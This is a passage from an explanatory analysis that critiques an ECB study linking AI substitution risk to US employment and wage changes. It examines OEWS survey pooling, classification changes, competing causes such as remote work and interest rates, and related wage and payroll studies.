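Economists sometimes call this the missing intercept problem ("intercept" is another name for the constant). To estimate the total effect, researchers must either compare whole economies or regions that adopted AI to different degrees, or model how workers and spending move between occupations. A better risk index, more detailed industry categories or more years of data would not solve the problem.

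### A survey built for snapshots

OEWS is very good at showing what jobs Americans have and what those jobs pay, but BLS, which produces it, "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis" and lists the problems with doing so. *Longitudinal data from the Occupational Employment Statistics survey* (Dey and Handwerker 2016), by two BLS economists, likewise describes the published estimates as "not designed for making comparisons over time".

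The main reason is that BLS combines six survey panels from three years to produce each set of estimates. Each panel is a new sample of roughly 186,000 to 189,000 workplaces, which BLS contacts in May or November. One panel is too small to produce reliable figures for some 830 occupations in hundreds of areas and industries. The May 2025 estimates use responses from November 2022, May and November 2023, May and November 2024, and May 2025.

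BLS updates the size of each industry every year from unemployment insurance records, but it cannot update the mix of occupations within an industry in the same way. It assumes that this mix changes slowly, and when that assumption is wrong, the estimates become a moving average over three years.

Suppose an employer with 100 staff, including ten graphic designers, answered the survey in November 2022, and by May 2025 still had 100 staff but only four designers. Dey, Piccone and Miller (2019) explain in *Model-based estimates for the Occupational Employment Statistics program* that BLS's current method uses an employer's own earlier answer as long as its industry, location and ownership match and its size is similar enough. The May 2025 estimates would therefore still include ten designers at this employer.

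This is a problem for the ECB's regression. The number of designers in an industry depends on the industry's size, which BLS keeps up to date, and on the share of staff who are designers, which lags behind. The sector fixed effects remove the growth that all jobs in the industry share, leaving mainly the change in the mix of occupations, which is the slowest-moving part of the data.

### When the gap began to widen faster

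The pooling makes it particularly hard to date a change to late 2022. Suppose designers make up 10% of an industry's staff until employers suddenly cut the share to 8%, after which nothing more changes. If each of the six panels counts equally, the estimates would look like this, depending on when the cut happened:

| Estimates for | Cut in April 2020 | Cut in April 2022 | Cut in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
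| May 2019 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| May 2020 | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| May 2021 | 9.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| May 2022 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| May 2023 | 8.0% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| May 2024 | 8.0% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| May 2025 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.3% |

In the published figures, a sudden cut in employment just after the release of ChatGPT would look like a decline that accelerates over the next two years and still isn't complete in 2025. A cut in April 2022, seven months before the release, would look similar, because five-sixths of it would appear only in the estimates for 2023 and later. An acceleration after late 2022 could therefore reflect a change that began earlier that year.

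The table is also evidence against the whole gap coming from a single shift in the first months of the pandemic. Such a shift would have stopped widening the gap by 2023, so the acceleration after that needs another explanation, whether AI or some other later change.

BLS acknowledged this kind of blurring during the pandemic. Its *Technical Notes for May 2020 OES Estimates* warned that the figures did not fully reflect the effects of COVID-19, because five of the six panels predated it. The ECB's estimate for 2020 therefore captures only part of the pandemic's first shock.

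The 15-point gap in 2025 is more reliable than the claim about when its growth accelerated. The May 2019 estimates use panels from November 2016 to May 2019, so they share no responses with the 2025 estimates. If the panels are weighted equally, the average responses in the two sets are still six years apart, dating from February 2018 and February 2024. If the gap was still growing in 2025, pooling older responses with newer ones probably also makes the latest estimate too small.

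### Changes of method and classification

BLS also changed how it calculates the estimates during the period. Until May 2020, it mainly weighted the responses to represent all employers. Since May 2021, it has used a model called MB3 to predict the staffing of each workplace that has no usable response. The model usually uses responses from ten workplaces similar in industry, location, ownership and size. It also gives more weight to recent responses. According to Dey and colleagues, a response from the current panel counts six times as much as one from five panels earlier. The extra weight should make the newer estimates less blurred than the table above suggests, at least where BLS has to predict the staffing.

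The six survey panels for May 2025 covered about 55% of US employment, and about a third of the sampled workplaces didn't respond, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had to model the staffing of employers that account for more than half of all jobs.

The change of method probably did not create the gap. Dey and colleagues calculated the May 2016 estimates both ways and found "general agreement". BLS's *Survey Methods and Reliability Statement for MB3 Research Estimates* describes the two kinds of estimates as directly comparable, although in its advice to users BLS warns that the change affects comparisons over time. BLS's *New estimation methodology* notes that the agency recalculated the figures for 2015 to 2020 with the new method, so researchers can largely avoid the problem. Moder and Pommer don't mention which version they used for 2019 and 2020. The recalculated figures would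 also have allowed them to check how high- and low-risk occupations were doing in the four years before 2019.

BLS has not fixed the pooling. In the 2021 memo *Implementing New Estimation Methodology for the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, Salmon explained that BLS researchers had recommended a new sample design as well as a new model, so that users could compare one year with the next. BLS adopted the new model but not the new sample design.

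Changes in the list of occupations are harder to correct for. BLS began moving to a new classification with the November 2018 panel, so four of the six panels behind the May 2019 estimates use the old classification and two use the new one. BLS had to combine some occupations to reconcile the two, and the first estimates based entirely on the new list are those for May 2021. There are no earlier figures for data scientists, for instance, so an analyst can't calculate their growth from 2019 and has to drop the occupation or merge it with others. An older occupation can also appear to shrink when some of its workers are reclassified into a new one.

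BLS also changed how it assigns people to occupations. Until May 2017, larger employers filled in forms that listed the occupations common in their industry. Since November 2017, employers have reported job titles and duties, and BLS staff have used them to assign occupations. Two of the six panels in the 2019 estimates come from the earlier system, compared with none in the 2025 estimates.

The published figures for managers suggest that such changes could be important. In OEWS, employment in management occupations rose 38%, from 8.1 million in May 2019 to 11.1 million in May 2025. That is more than six times the growth rate for all jobs, and the extra 3.1 million managers make up over a third of the total increase in employment. Some of this growth may be real, but changes in classification and method probably account for part of it. BLS sets total employment from separate records, so any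 jobs it newly counts as management must come out of other occupations. This could widen or narrow the ECB's gap, depending on which risk groups gain and lose jobs, and sector fixed effects would not correct for it.

### Who is missing, and what came later

OEWS leaves out the self-employed, which matters for occupations such as graphic design, where many people freelance. A designer who loses a staff job and starts freelancing drops out of the count. A freelancer whose clients switch to AI was never in the count, so that loss doesn't appear. The survey also counts part-time and full-time jobs equally, so if an employer halves everyone's hours, measured employment doesn't fall.

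The figures end in May 2025, more than a year before the ECB published its study, and the average survey response behind them is older. They don't show how businesses have used the AI systems released since then. BLS usually publishes new estimates in late March or early April, so those for May 2026 should appear in spring 2027. They will reuse four of the six survey panels behind the May 2025 figures.

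## Whether AI caused the gap between occupations

Moder and Pommer write that their regression "confirms that AI has already led to a reallocation of jobs". That is true only if, without AI, high-risk and low-risk jobs in the same industry would have grown at the same rate between 2019 and 2025. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. It matters because the measured gap is a sum:

Measured gap = effect of AI on the gap + gap that would have opened anyway

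The 15-percentage-point gap measures the effect of AI only if high-risk and low-risk jobs would have grown at the same rate without AI. If high-risk jobs would have grown 6 points less than low-risk jobs without AI, its effect was only 9 points. If they would have grown 5 points more, its effect was 20 points.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers usually check the years before it arrived. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (2026) says the two groups of occupations should move together beforehand, then separate at some point afterwards and stay apart. If they were already drifting apart, they might well have continued to do so without AI.

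Moder and Pommer show no data from before 2019, so readers can't apply the first part of the test. They also say in a footnote that AI probably affected the American labour market before then. If so, AI could have partly caused even a gap that existed before 2019, and 2019 is not a baseline free of AI's effects.

### Office work was shrinking long before 2019

Many of the occupations that AI now threatens were already in decline. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that secretarial jobs and back-office jobs such as billing had shrunk by more than half since 1990 as a share of all US jobs. If a share halves over 34 years at a steady pace, it falls by about 2% a year, or about 11.5% over six years. Occupations shrinking at that rate would have fallen far behind the rest between 2019 and 2025 even without ChatGPT.

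Office and administrative support peaked at over 16% of employment in 1980, according to a research abstract in Job Market Monitor's *Future of work computerization of white collar jobs* (2019). In September 2020, the *Office and administrative support* entry in the BLS Occupational Outlook Handbook projected that the group would lose 959,700 jobs, or 5%, between 2019 and 2029 as technology took over some of the work. These figures imply about 19 million office jobs in 2019, roughly 13% of the national total.

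Most of these office jobs are probably in the ECB's high-risk group, because routine office work scores high on exposure and low on several components of complementarity. If all of them are, they made up over a third of that group in 2019. At the pace BLS projected, office jobs would have fallen by about 3% in six years, while total employment grew by 5.9%. If every other occupation, high-risk or low-risk, would have grown by 5.9% without AI, the old trend in office jobs alone would have opened a gap of about 3 points between the two groups. This is only a rough estimate, because the regression may weight occupations differently and BLS may have allowed for some effects of AI in its projection.

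Sector fixed effects can't remove a decline of this kind, because it occurs across industries. Suppose online forms and shared calendars reduce the need for secretaries everywhere. In hospitals, secretarial jobs fall by 5% while nursing jobs grow by 10%. In schools, secretarial jobs fall by 12% while teaching jobs grow by 3%. The fixed effects account for schools growing 7 points less than hospitals, but the 15-point gap inside each industry remains, and the regression attributes it to AI risk. To remove it, Moder and Pommer would have had to subtract each occupation's growth rate before 2019.

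Some high-risk occupations had been growing, however. Deming and colleagues found that jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024, mostly because of software. Programmers score as high-risk on the ECB's index, so their earlier growth would have narrowed the gap. After correcting for past trends, AI would therefore probably account for less of the decline in clerical work and more of any slowdown in software.

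A break from these trends would be evidence of AI's effect. In July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, BLS published a study of occupations that writers on automation had called especially vulnerable. It compared their growth from 1999 to 2009 with their growth from 2008 to 2018 and with projections to 2029, and found little sign that job losses were speeding up.

### Counting older AI

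ChatGPT appeared more than halfway through the period from May 2019 to May 2025. Moder and Pommer reply in a footnote that AI also includes older applications, such as image recognition and automated translation. Their index is consistent with this, because Felten and colleagues built it around such uses. Deming and colleagues suspect that older AI reduced employment in shops. The number of retail sales workers in the United States fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. Over the same period, online retailers were using AI to set prices, recommend products and manage stock. But Deming and colleagues call this evidence only "suggestive", and online shopping would probably have hurt shops even without AI.

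Counting older AI also makes the ECB's claim harder to test. Without a starting date for AI, almost any decline in office work since the mid-2010s can be attributed to it, and there is no earlier period for comparison. The BLS study more clearly separated AI from office software, self-service, e-commerce and offshoring, which do not depend on machine learning, and warned that the effects of these other causes might continue. Translation software may well have reduced translators' work before 2022, but it is much harder to believe that the AI available in 2019 held back employment across a group of occupations containing a third of American jobs.

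Data on which employers used AI would help to separate its effects from those of these older technologies. The ECB regression doesn't include such data, so the industry's slowest adopters count as much towards the "impact of AI" as its fastest.

### The pandemic

Sector fixed effects account for the pandemic-era collapse and recovery of whole industries, such as restaurants, but not for lasting changes in how an industry works. If hospitals introduced online check-in during the pandemic and never rehired their receptionists, the gap would widen for reasons unrelated to AI.

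A single shock in 2020 would not explain why the gap kept widening after 2023, but a slower adjustment to the pandemic might. Deming and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had changed rapidly since the pandemic, after a very stable decade. They did not determine whether this was a temporary response to COVID-19 or an early sign of AI's effects.

The pandemic also set off a hiring boom in technology. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, point out that job adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply, as if firms were correcting for overhiring. Such a correction explains a downturn after 2022 well, but it explains the ECB's gap less well, because the ECB compares 2025 with 2019. If firms hired 100 extra programmers in 2021 and dismissed them in 2023, the net change between 2019 and 2025 would be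 zero.

### Remote work

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation because it spread through much the same occupations that are exposed to AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) ranked 683 occupations by their exposure to generative AI, using ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and by the share of job adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and accountants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. If a study includes only one of the two factors, its estimate of that factor's effect will tend to include the other's effect as well.

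Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work makes inexperienced staff less attractive to employers, because supervising them takes more of senior colleagues' time and they learn more slowly. To test this, they used data on 243 million new hires from online CVs and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They estimated how the junior share of new hires changed from 2023 in occupations more exposed to AI or remote work, first with each kind of exposure separately and then with both in one regression. The joint regression in effect compares occupations equally suited to remote work but with different exposure to AI, and vice versa.

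The table shows the change in the junior share, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of extra exposure. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.)

| Comparison | Exposure | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Occupations within states | Generative AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Occupational groups within firms | Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
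| Occupational groups within firms | Generative AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |

Including both remote work and AI reduces the remote-work estimate by about a sixth and the AI estimate by about 70%. Lambert and Schindler then looked at firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. Hiring at these firms later shifted away from beginners by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more than at firms with similar exposure scores that had not advertised remote jobs.

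If the AI scores are less accurate than the remote work scores, an effect of AI could be wrongly attributed to remote work. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and found that the AI scores would have to contain an implausible amount of random error to explain their result. They also tried other measures of exposure to AI and remote work, and the estimate for remote work was larger than the one for AI in 22 of 24 combinations. One of the two exceptions used a later AI index by Felten and colleagues, whose 2021 index underlies the ECB's scores. But Lambert and Schindler had no data on which firms used AI, so they could test the role of remote work more directly than that of AI.

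Other research also links young workers' difficulties to remote work. The New York Fed roughly estimates that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from AI exposure.

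All of this mainly concerns beginners, while the ECB's gap is in the number of jobs in an occupation. If a bank hires ten experienced analysts instead of ten graduates, the junior share of hiring falls but the number of analysts stays the same. The ECB's index also probably overlaps less with remote work than the scores Lambert and Schindler used, because its high-risk group includes warehouse work, which can't be done from home. Remote work is therefore a strong explanation for young workers' troubles but a fairly weak one for the 15-point gap.

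Remote work and AI may also have caused the gap together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke office jobs into separate digital tasks that are easier to automate. In that case, a regression that controls for remote work also removes part of AI's real effect.

### Interest rates

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) offers another explanation, that higher interest rates may have hurt entry-level jobs more than AI did. The US Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, which made it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. Axios reported the argument in January 2026 in *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*. Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which has a commercial interest in AI's reputation.

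Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed 238 million American job adverts. Vacancies in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in these occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors especially sensitive to borrowing costs and uncertainty. Adverts for exposed occupations had also fallen more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

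Much of this argument doesn't apply to the ECB's result. If banks stop hiring because rates are high, the sector fixed effect for banks absorbs the slowdown. Interest rates can explain the gap only if they hurt high-risk jobs more than low-risk jobs in the same industry. This could happen if, for example, programmers mostly work on new projects that firms can postpone, but the 38% figure is not evidence that it did.

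The Stanford economists behind the best-known payroll study of young workers have also disputed the argument. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used earlier estimates of how strongly employment in different occupations responds to interest rates, and found that jobs more exposed to AI were, on average, less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The estimates come from a 2020 paper by Zens and colleagues, which Iscenko and Curto Millet cite for nearly the opposite point, that higher rates do more harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate. The estimates also cover broader groups of occupations than the AI scores do, so they can't settle the matter.

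If high interest rates were the main cause, the damage should also have eased after rates peaked. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that the employment gap among young workers was still widening in mid-2026.

### Trouble that began in early 2022

The job adverts raise a problem for any account that starts with ChatGPT, whether or not interest rates are the reason. Frank and colleagues found the same timing in unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. For each of 22 broad occupational groups in each state, they estimated the risk of being out of work and claiming benefits:

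Risk = 4 × claimants ÷ (4 × claimants + people employed)

The records cover one week a month, so multiplying the number of claimants by four scales it up to the whole month. With 10 claimants and 960 people employed, the risk is 40 ÷ (40 + 960), or 4%.

In the most exposed occupations, this risk reached a low in early 2022 and began to rise months before ChatGPT's release. It levelled off after the release. The table gives averages for some of the groups, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

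| Occupational group | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2023–25 | Change from 2022 | Change from 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | +87% | +19% |
| Arts, design and media | 5.0% | 3.5% | 5.3% | +51% | +7% |
| Office and administrative support | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | +22% | −3% |
| Education | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | +25% | −12% |
| Construction | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% | +5% | −25% |

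The increases since 2022 look alarming partly because 2022 was an unusually good year. The risk for office workers has hardly changed from the years before the pandemic. The table still supports the existence of a gap like the ECB's, because its last column shows that computing and design have done worse than before the pandemic while construction has done much better. However, the monthly timing raises doubts about the gap's cause.

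Frank and colleagues used a statistical procedure to find the months in which the risk shifted. They found a shift in April 2022 at all five levels of AI exposure, including the lowest, so something changed across the whole labour market that spring. Only the three most exposed levels had another shift between April and June 2023, and their risk then flattened or fell. In a few states, including California and Washington, the risk for computer workers rose after ChatGPT's release, and Frank and colleagues accept that AI may have contributed there.

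The New York Fed's economists found a similar result using job adverts and Anthropic's observed exposure score. Adverts for more exposed occupations began to fall behind before 2022, with no clear further break after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. By contrast, the Dallas Fed found that job openings in Texas fell after the release in occupations whose tasks generative AI can automate, even at long-established firms. That timing is consistent with AI causing the fall, but it could also have continued an earlier decline.

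A single drop in hiring can explain why the gap in adverts stopped growing while the ECB's gap in employment continued to widen. Suppose 1,000 people work in an occupation, 15% leave each year, and employers hire 150 replacements. Then hiring falls to 120 a year and stays there. Employment drops to 970 after one year, 945 after two and 923 after three, and eventually levels off near 800. So a slump in hiring that began in spring 2022 could keep widening the employment gap through 2025 without any further cause. The averaging in the ECB's data would also make much of the slump's effect appear only after ChatGPT's release.

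Frank and colleagues considered whether earlier AI could have caused the turn in 2022. GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, became publicly available that June. It might have affected programmers, but not the office workers, engineers and lawyers whose risk rose at about the same time. Frank and colleagues also hypothesize that a change in US tax rules could have caused the turn. From 2022, firms had to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it at once.

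Frank and colleagues did test the role of interest rates. Exposed occupations seemed to deteriorate sharply after ChatGPT's release, but the deterioration disappeared when the model allowed rates to affect those occupations differently from others. In their data, however, the main US interest rate was above 3% in only two months before the release, so the data can hardly distinguish the effect of high rates from that of ChatGPT. They acknowledge this and do not claim that rates were the cause. Their result mainly shows that November 2022 is a poor dividing line between the periods before and after AI.

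### How much of the gap to credit to AI

AI probably accounts for some of the 15 points, but less than half. This is a judgement, since no study has measured how much each cause contributed to the ECB's gap. The long decline of office work could plausibly explain a few points by itself. Remote work, interest rates and the aftermath of the pandemic may explain more, although each explains the gap between occupations less well than it explains the troubles of young workers.

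The best reason to doubt that generative AI had a large effect is that it had little time to have one. The average survey response behind the ECB's 2025 figures dates from February 2024. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Census Bureau figures showing that fewer than 6% of businesses with at least 250 employees were using AI to produce goods or services in late 2023. Staff may have used chatbots without the firm counting it, and employers may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve. But generative AI could have caused most of the gap by then only if a few adopters had cut employment very deeply, or if many other firms had acted on expectations alone.

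Employment figures for earlier years could change this judgement considerably. A gap of 15 points over six years averages 2.5 points a year. If high-risk jobs were already falling behind at that rate between 2015 and 2019, AI would account for little of the gap. If the two groups grew at similar rates until 2022, AI would be a much more likely cause of most of the gap, although other changes that year could also be responsible.

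## What happened to wages

Moder and Pommer also ran their regression on median hourly wages and found that AI substitution risk had made no significant difference to wage growth since 2019. They warn that the effects on income may grow as the labour market adjusts and AI improves.

### What "no significant effect" leaves open

Economists usually call an estimate "not significant" if its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, includes zero. "No significant impact" on wages therefore does not mean "no impact". The interval may be narrow enough to rule out any large effect, or so wide that it rules out very little. Moder and Pommer show it as a shaded band in a chart and give no figures in the text.

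Apollo's study of AI and jobs shows how much the width matters. In one version, Edlich and Slok counted an occupation as exposed only if people had used Claude for at least 60% of its tasks, which left seven occupations. They found no significant effect on either pay or employment. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for employment gives:

−0.0715 ± 1.96 × 0.0812 = −0.231 to +0.088

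These numbers are logarithms. In percentages, the two intervals are:

| Outcome | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after inflation | −0.0174 | 0.0143 | −4.4% to +1.1% |
| Employment | −0.0715 | 0.0812 | −20.6% to +9.2% |

Neither the pay result nor the employment result is statistically significant, but only the pay result is informative, because its confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 4%. The interval for employment includes a fall of 15%, about the size of the ECB's gap.

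### How pay can hold steady while jobs shift

Wages adjust slowly because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so weaker demand tends to affect new recruits first. If a firm replaces a sixth of its staff each year and starts paying new recruits 10% less, its average pay falls by less than 2% in the first year. The three-year pooling in the ECB's data further blurs recent changes in pay.

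The median wage can also rise because junior jobs disappear. Suppose five designers earn $20, $22, $30, $36 and $42 an hour, so the median is $30. The two lowest-paid leave, and the firm uses AI instead of replacing them. The other three still earn $30, $36 and $42, so the median rises by 20% to $36 although nobody has had a raise. If the firm then cuts everyone's pay by a sixth, to $25, $30 and $35, the median returns to its original $30, even though two jobs have gone and the three remaining designers earn less.

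This composition effect is smaller when an occupation loses a smaller share of its jobs. If 100 workers are ranked by pay and each worker near the middle earns about 1% more than the one below, removing the 15 lowest-paid moves the median up seven or eight places, or about 7.5%, while removing the four lowest-paid raises it by about 2%. The loss of junior jobs could therefore hide a moderate fall in pay, but probably not a collapse.

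Computer systems design may be a real example. In the Dallas Fed article *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis reports that employment in this industry has fallen 5% since ChatGPT's release, while average weekly pay has risen 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. Davis suggests that AI replaces the textbook knowledge of new graduates but makes experience more valuable. That may be right, but hiring fewer beginners would raise average pay even if experience had not become more valuable.

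Much like the ECB, Davis found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022 across 205 occupations. But this average seems to combine gains and losses. In occupations where experienced workers earn no more than beginners, wages grew about 0.28 percentage points a year slower for each standard deviation of extra exposure. Where experience pays unusually well, they grew about 0.2 points a year faster.

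Changes in the supply of workers can also offset the effect of changes in demand on wages. If firms want fewer programmers, programmers' pay tends to fall. If students then choose other careers, employers have fewer applicants, and pay may recover while the number of programmers keeps shrinking. Moder and Pommer acknowledge in a footnote that their method cannot separate supply from demand.

Pay and employment can move in opposite directions for decades. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two office jobs that computers had changed, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Over 40 years, the number of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their pay rose by 39%, and the number of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their pay fell by 13%. In their theory, automating the routine part of a job supports pay because fewer people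 can do the expert work that remains, while automating the expert part holds pay down because more people can do the job. An exposure score does not distinguish between these cases.

### Apollo's estimate of lower pay

Edlich and Slok's main result, published in July 2026, is the reverse of the ECB's. They estimate that pay after inflation grew 6.7% less in highly exposed occupations after 2023, and they find no detectable effect on employment. Both studies use the same government survey but in different ways.

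| | Moder and Pommer | Edlich and Slok |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of AI | Substitution risk | Recorded use of Claude |
| Measure of pay | Median hourly wage | Mean annual wage, after inflation |
| Period | Each year from 2020 to 2025, compared with 2019 | 2023–25, compared with 2015–22 |
| Controls | Differences between industries | Permanent differences between occupations; changes common to all occupations in a year |
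| Effect on pay | Not significant | −6.7% |
| Effect on employment | −15 percentage points | Not significant |

Apollo's main estimates for pay and employment are almost the same size, at −0.0667 and −0.0639, but the standard error for employment is nearly five times as large. These estimates don't support Edlich and Slok's conclusion that firms are benefiting from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) summarized that conclusion as "you get to keep your job, but you'll make less money doing it". Apollo measured pay more precisely than employment, but that isn't evidence that jobs were safer.

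The 6.7% is probably also too high. Edlich and Slok define an occupation as highly exposed if people have used Claude for at least half of its tasks, and only 11 of their 321 occupations qualify. The effect on pay shrinks to 1.9% with the cut-off at 40%, and to 1.7% with it at 60%. The paper wrongly describes 6.7% as lying between these two figures.

The discrepancy may arise because the main regressions used the exposure score itself, which runs from 0 to 1, instead of a yes-or-no definition. Edlich and Slok report an estimate for blue-collar workers, which should be impossible under the yes-or-no definition because none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. If the regressions did use the score, 6.7% is the predicted difference between an occupation with no recorded use of Claude and one with recorded use in every task. No occupation is close to having recorded use in every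 task, as even programmers score only 0.75.

The raw figures in the paper's appendix also suggest a smaller effect. Between 2022 and 2024, average pay after inflation fell by 0.9% in the 11 exposed occupations and rose by 0.4% across all 321, counting each occupation equally. But it rose by 2.6% for customer service representatives, who make up almost half of the workers in the exposed group.

Apollo reports a 24.3% fall in pay growth for exposed service workers. Edlich and Slok mention childcare workers, waiters and police officers as examples of service jobs, but the only service occupation among the 11 is medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictation and make up about 0.03% of the workforce. Their pay after inflation fell by just 1.5% between 2022 and 2024. Because the estimate depends heavily on this one small occupation, it is not evidence that AI is holding down the pay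 of waiters or police officers. Edlich and Slok advise caution because the sample is small.

Unlike the ECB, Apollo did not control for industry-wide changes. Three of its 11 exposed occupations are computing jobs, so the end of the technology hiring boom could look like an effect of AI. 凤凰网科技 also quotes Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute as saying that the gap could have widened partly because money saved on cheaper software raised other workers' pay.

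Measures of recorded AI use also combine very different ways of working with it. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found lower pay where people mostly handed tasks over to Claude and higher pay where they worked through tasks with it. The two researchers compared pay levels in a single year, so they could not tell whether AI had changed anyone's pay.

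Apollo is an asset manager and discloses that it may hold investments at odds with the paper's views. This is a reason to check the work, but it doesn't show which way any bias would run. Vanguard, another investment firm, reached the opposite conclusion. According to The Donut (2025), Vanguard found that pay after inflation rose 3.8% in highly exposed occupations between mid-2023 and mid-2025, compared with 0.7% in all others.

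### Lower pay for new hires

Freelancers agree a new price for each job, so AI can affect their earnings much sooner than it affects salaries. Moder and Pommer cite *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023), by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, as one of the few studies of AI and income. The study found that freelancers in highly affected occupations on a large online hiring platform lost both work and earnings after generative AI arrived. Their rates did not necessarily fall, because getting fewer jobs also lowers earnings.

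In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) provide better evidence on employees' pay. They used the same survey and measure of pay as the ECB, adjusted for inflation, but studied only office-based industries such as finance and professional services. They measured exposure to AI with the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, compared occupations within the same industry and year, and controlled for remote work. By 2025, median pay had fallen by 4.9% in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to those at the 10th. They found no significant change in employment.

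The size of the effect depends heavily on how the data are weighted. In the main analysis, some jobs get extra weight so that the more and less exposed ones are otherwise similar, and the average fall for 2023–25 is 4.6%. Without that weighting, the fall is about 1.3% for the same difference in exposure. The ECB's regression could easily have missed an effect that small.

The choice of occupations may explain more of the difference. The ECB's high-risk group includes economists and graphic designers, while its low-risk group includes high school teachers. According to Apollo's appendix, pay after inflation fell between 2022 and 2024 by 4.9% for economists, 0.9% for graphic designers and 1.2% for high school teachers. A fall in high-risk pay is harder to detect when low-risk pay is falling too. The ECB's earlier base year probably matters less, because Azar and colleagues found no clear difference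 in pay trends between more and less exposed jobs from 2018 to 2022.

Azar and colleagues also examined new jobs, using data from online CVs and job adverts up to June 2026. Starting pay had fallen by 10.8% in highly exposed jobs relative to the least exposed, and advertised pay by 8.7%. The starting-pay figures are partly modelled, but the fall in advertised pay supports them. Starting pay fell by about 7.5% in junior posts and 3.2% in mid-level ones, and did not change significantly in senior ones. The fall affected junior workers over 40 as well as young ones, and differences in education or experience explained little of the overall fall.

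The share of exposed workers who moved straight to another employer each year also fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, but these workers were no more likely to leave work for a long period. If workers have fewer outside offers, employers can pay them less without losing them. This would explain how pay could weaken before jobs disappear, although lower demand for the work could have caused both the weaker pay and the drop in moves.

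Some evidence conflicts with this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in payroll records that employers had mainly changed how many people they employed, not how much they paid them. According to 凤凰网科技, Daron Acemoglu told CNBC that there was still no convincing evidence of a significant effect on wages in any industry or group. He nonetheless expects AI to affect pay in the US more than employment, because people change jobs often and the safety net is weak.

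AI has probably reduced starting pay in some exposed office jobs, but its effect on overall pay in those jobs looks smaller and is uncertain. National figures cannot isolate AI's effect. American wages fell by 0.4% after inflation in the year to June 2026, but pay growth was also returning to normal after the pandemic's labour shortages. Higher-paid industries like technology and professional services were also cutting staff while lower-paid ones like restaurants, hotels and health care were hiring, which lowers average pay even if no individual takes a pay cut.

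## What payroll records show about young workers

A study that groups together everyone in an occupation can miss a change that affects only beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses payroll records, which include workers' ages, to study young workers. They released the paper in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data through June 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers with more than 26 million workers. They followed a fixed set of firms with records for every month since January 2021, so that ADP gaining or losing customers would not look like a change in employment. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by the GPT-4 exposure ratings and divided them into fifths, which have equal numbers of occupations but different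 numbers of workers. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth had 38% of the sample's workers and the least exposed had 6%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a public website that updates the main results monthly.

### A shortfall of 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2%, while every older age group grew.

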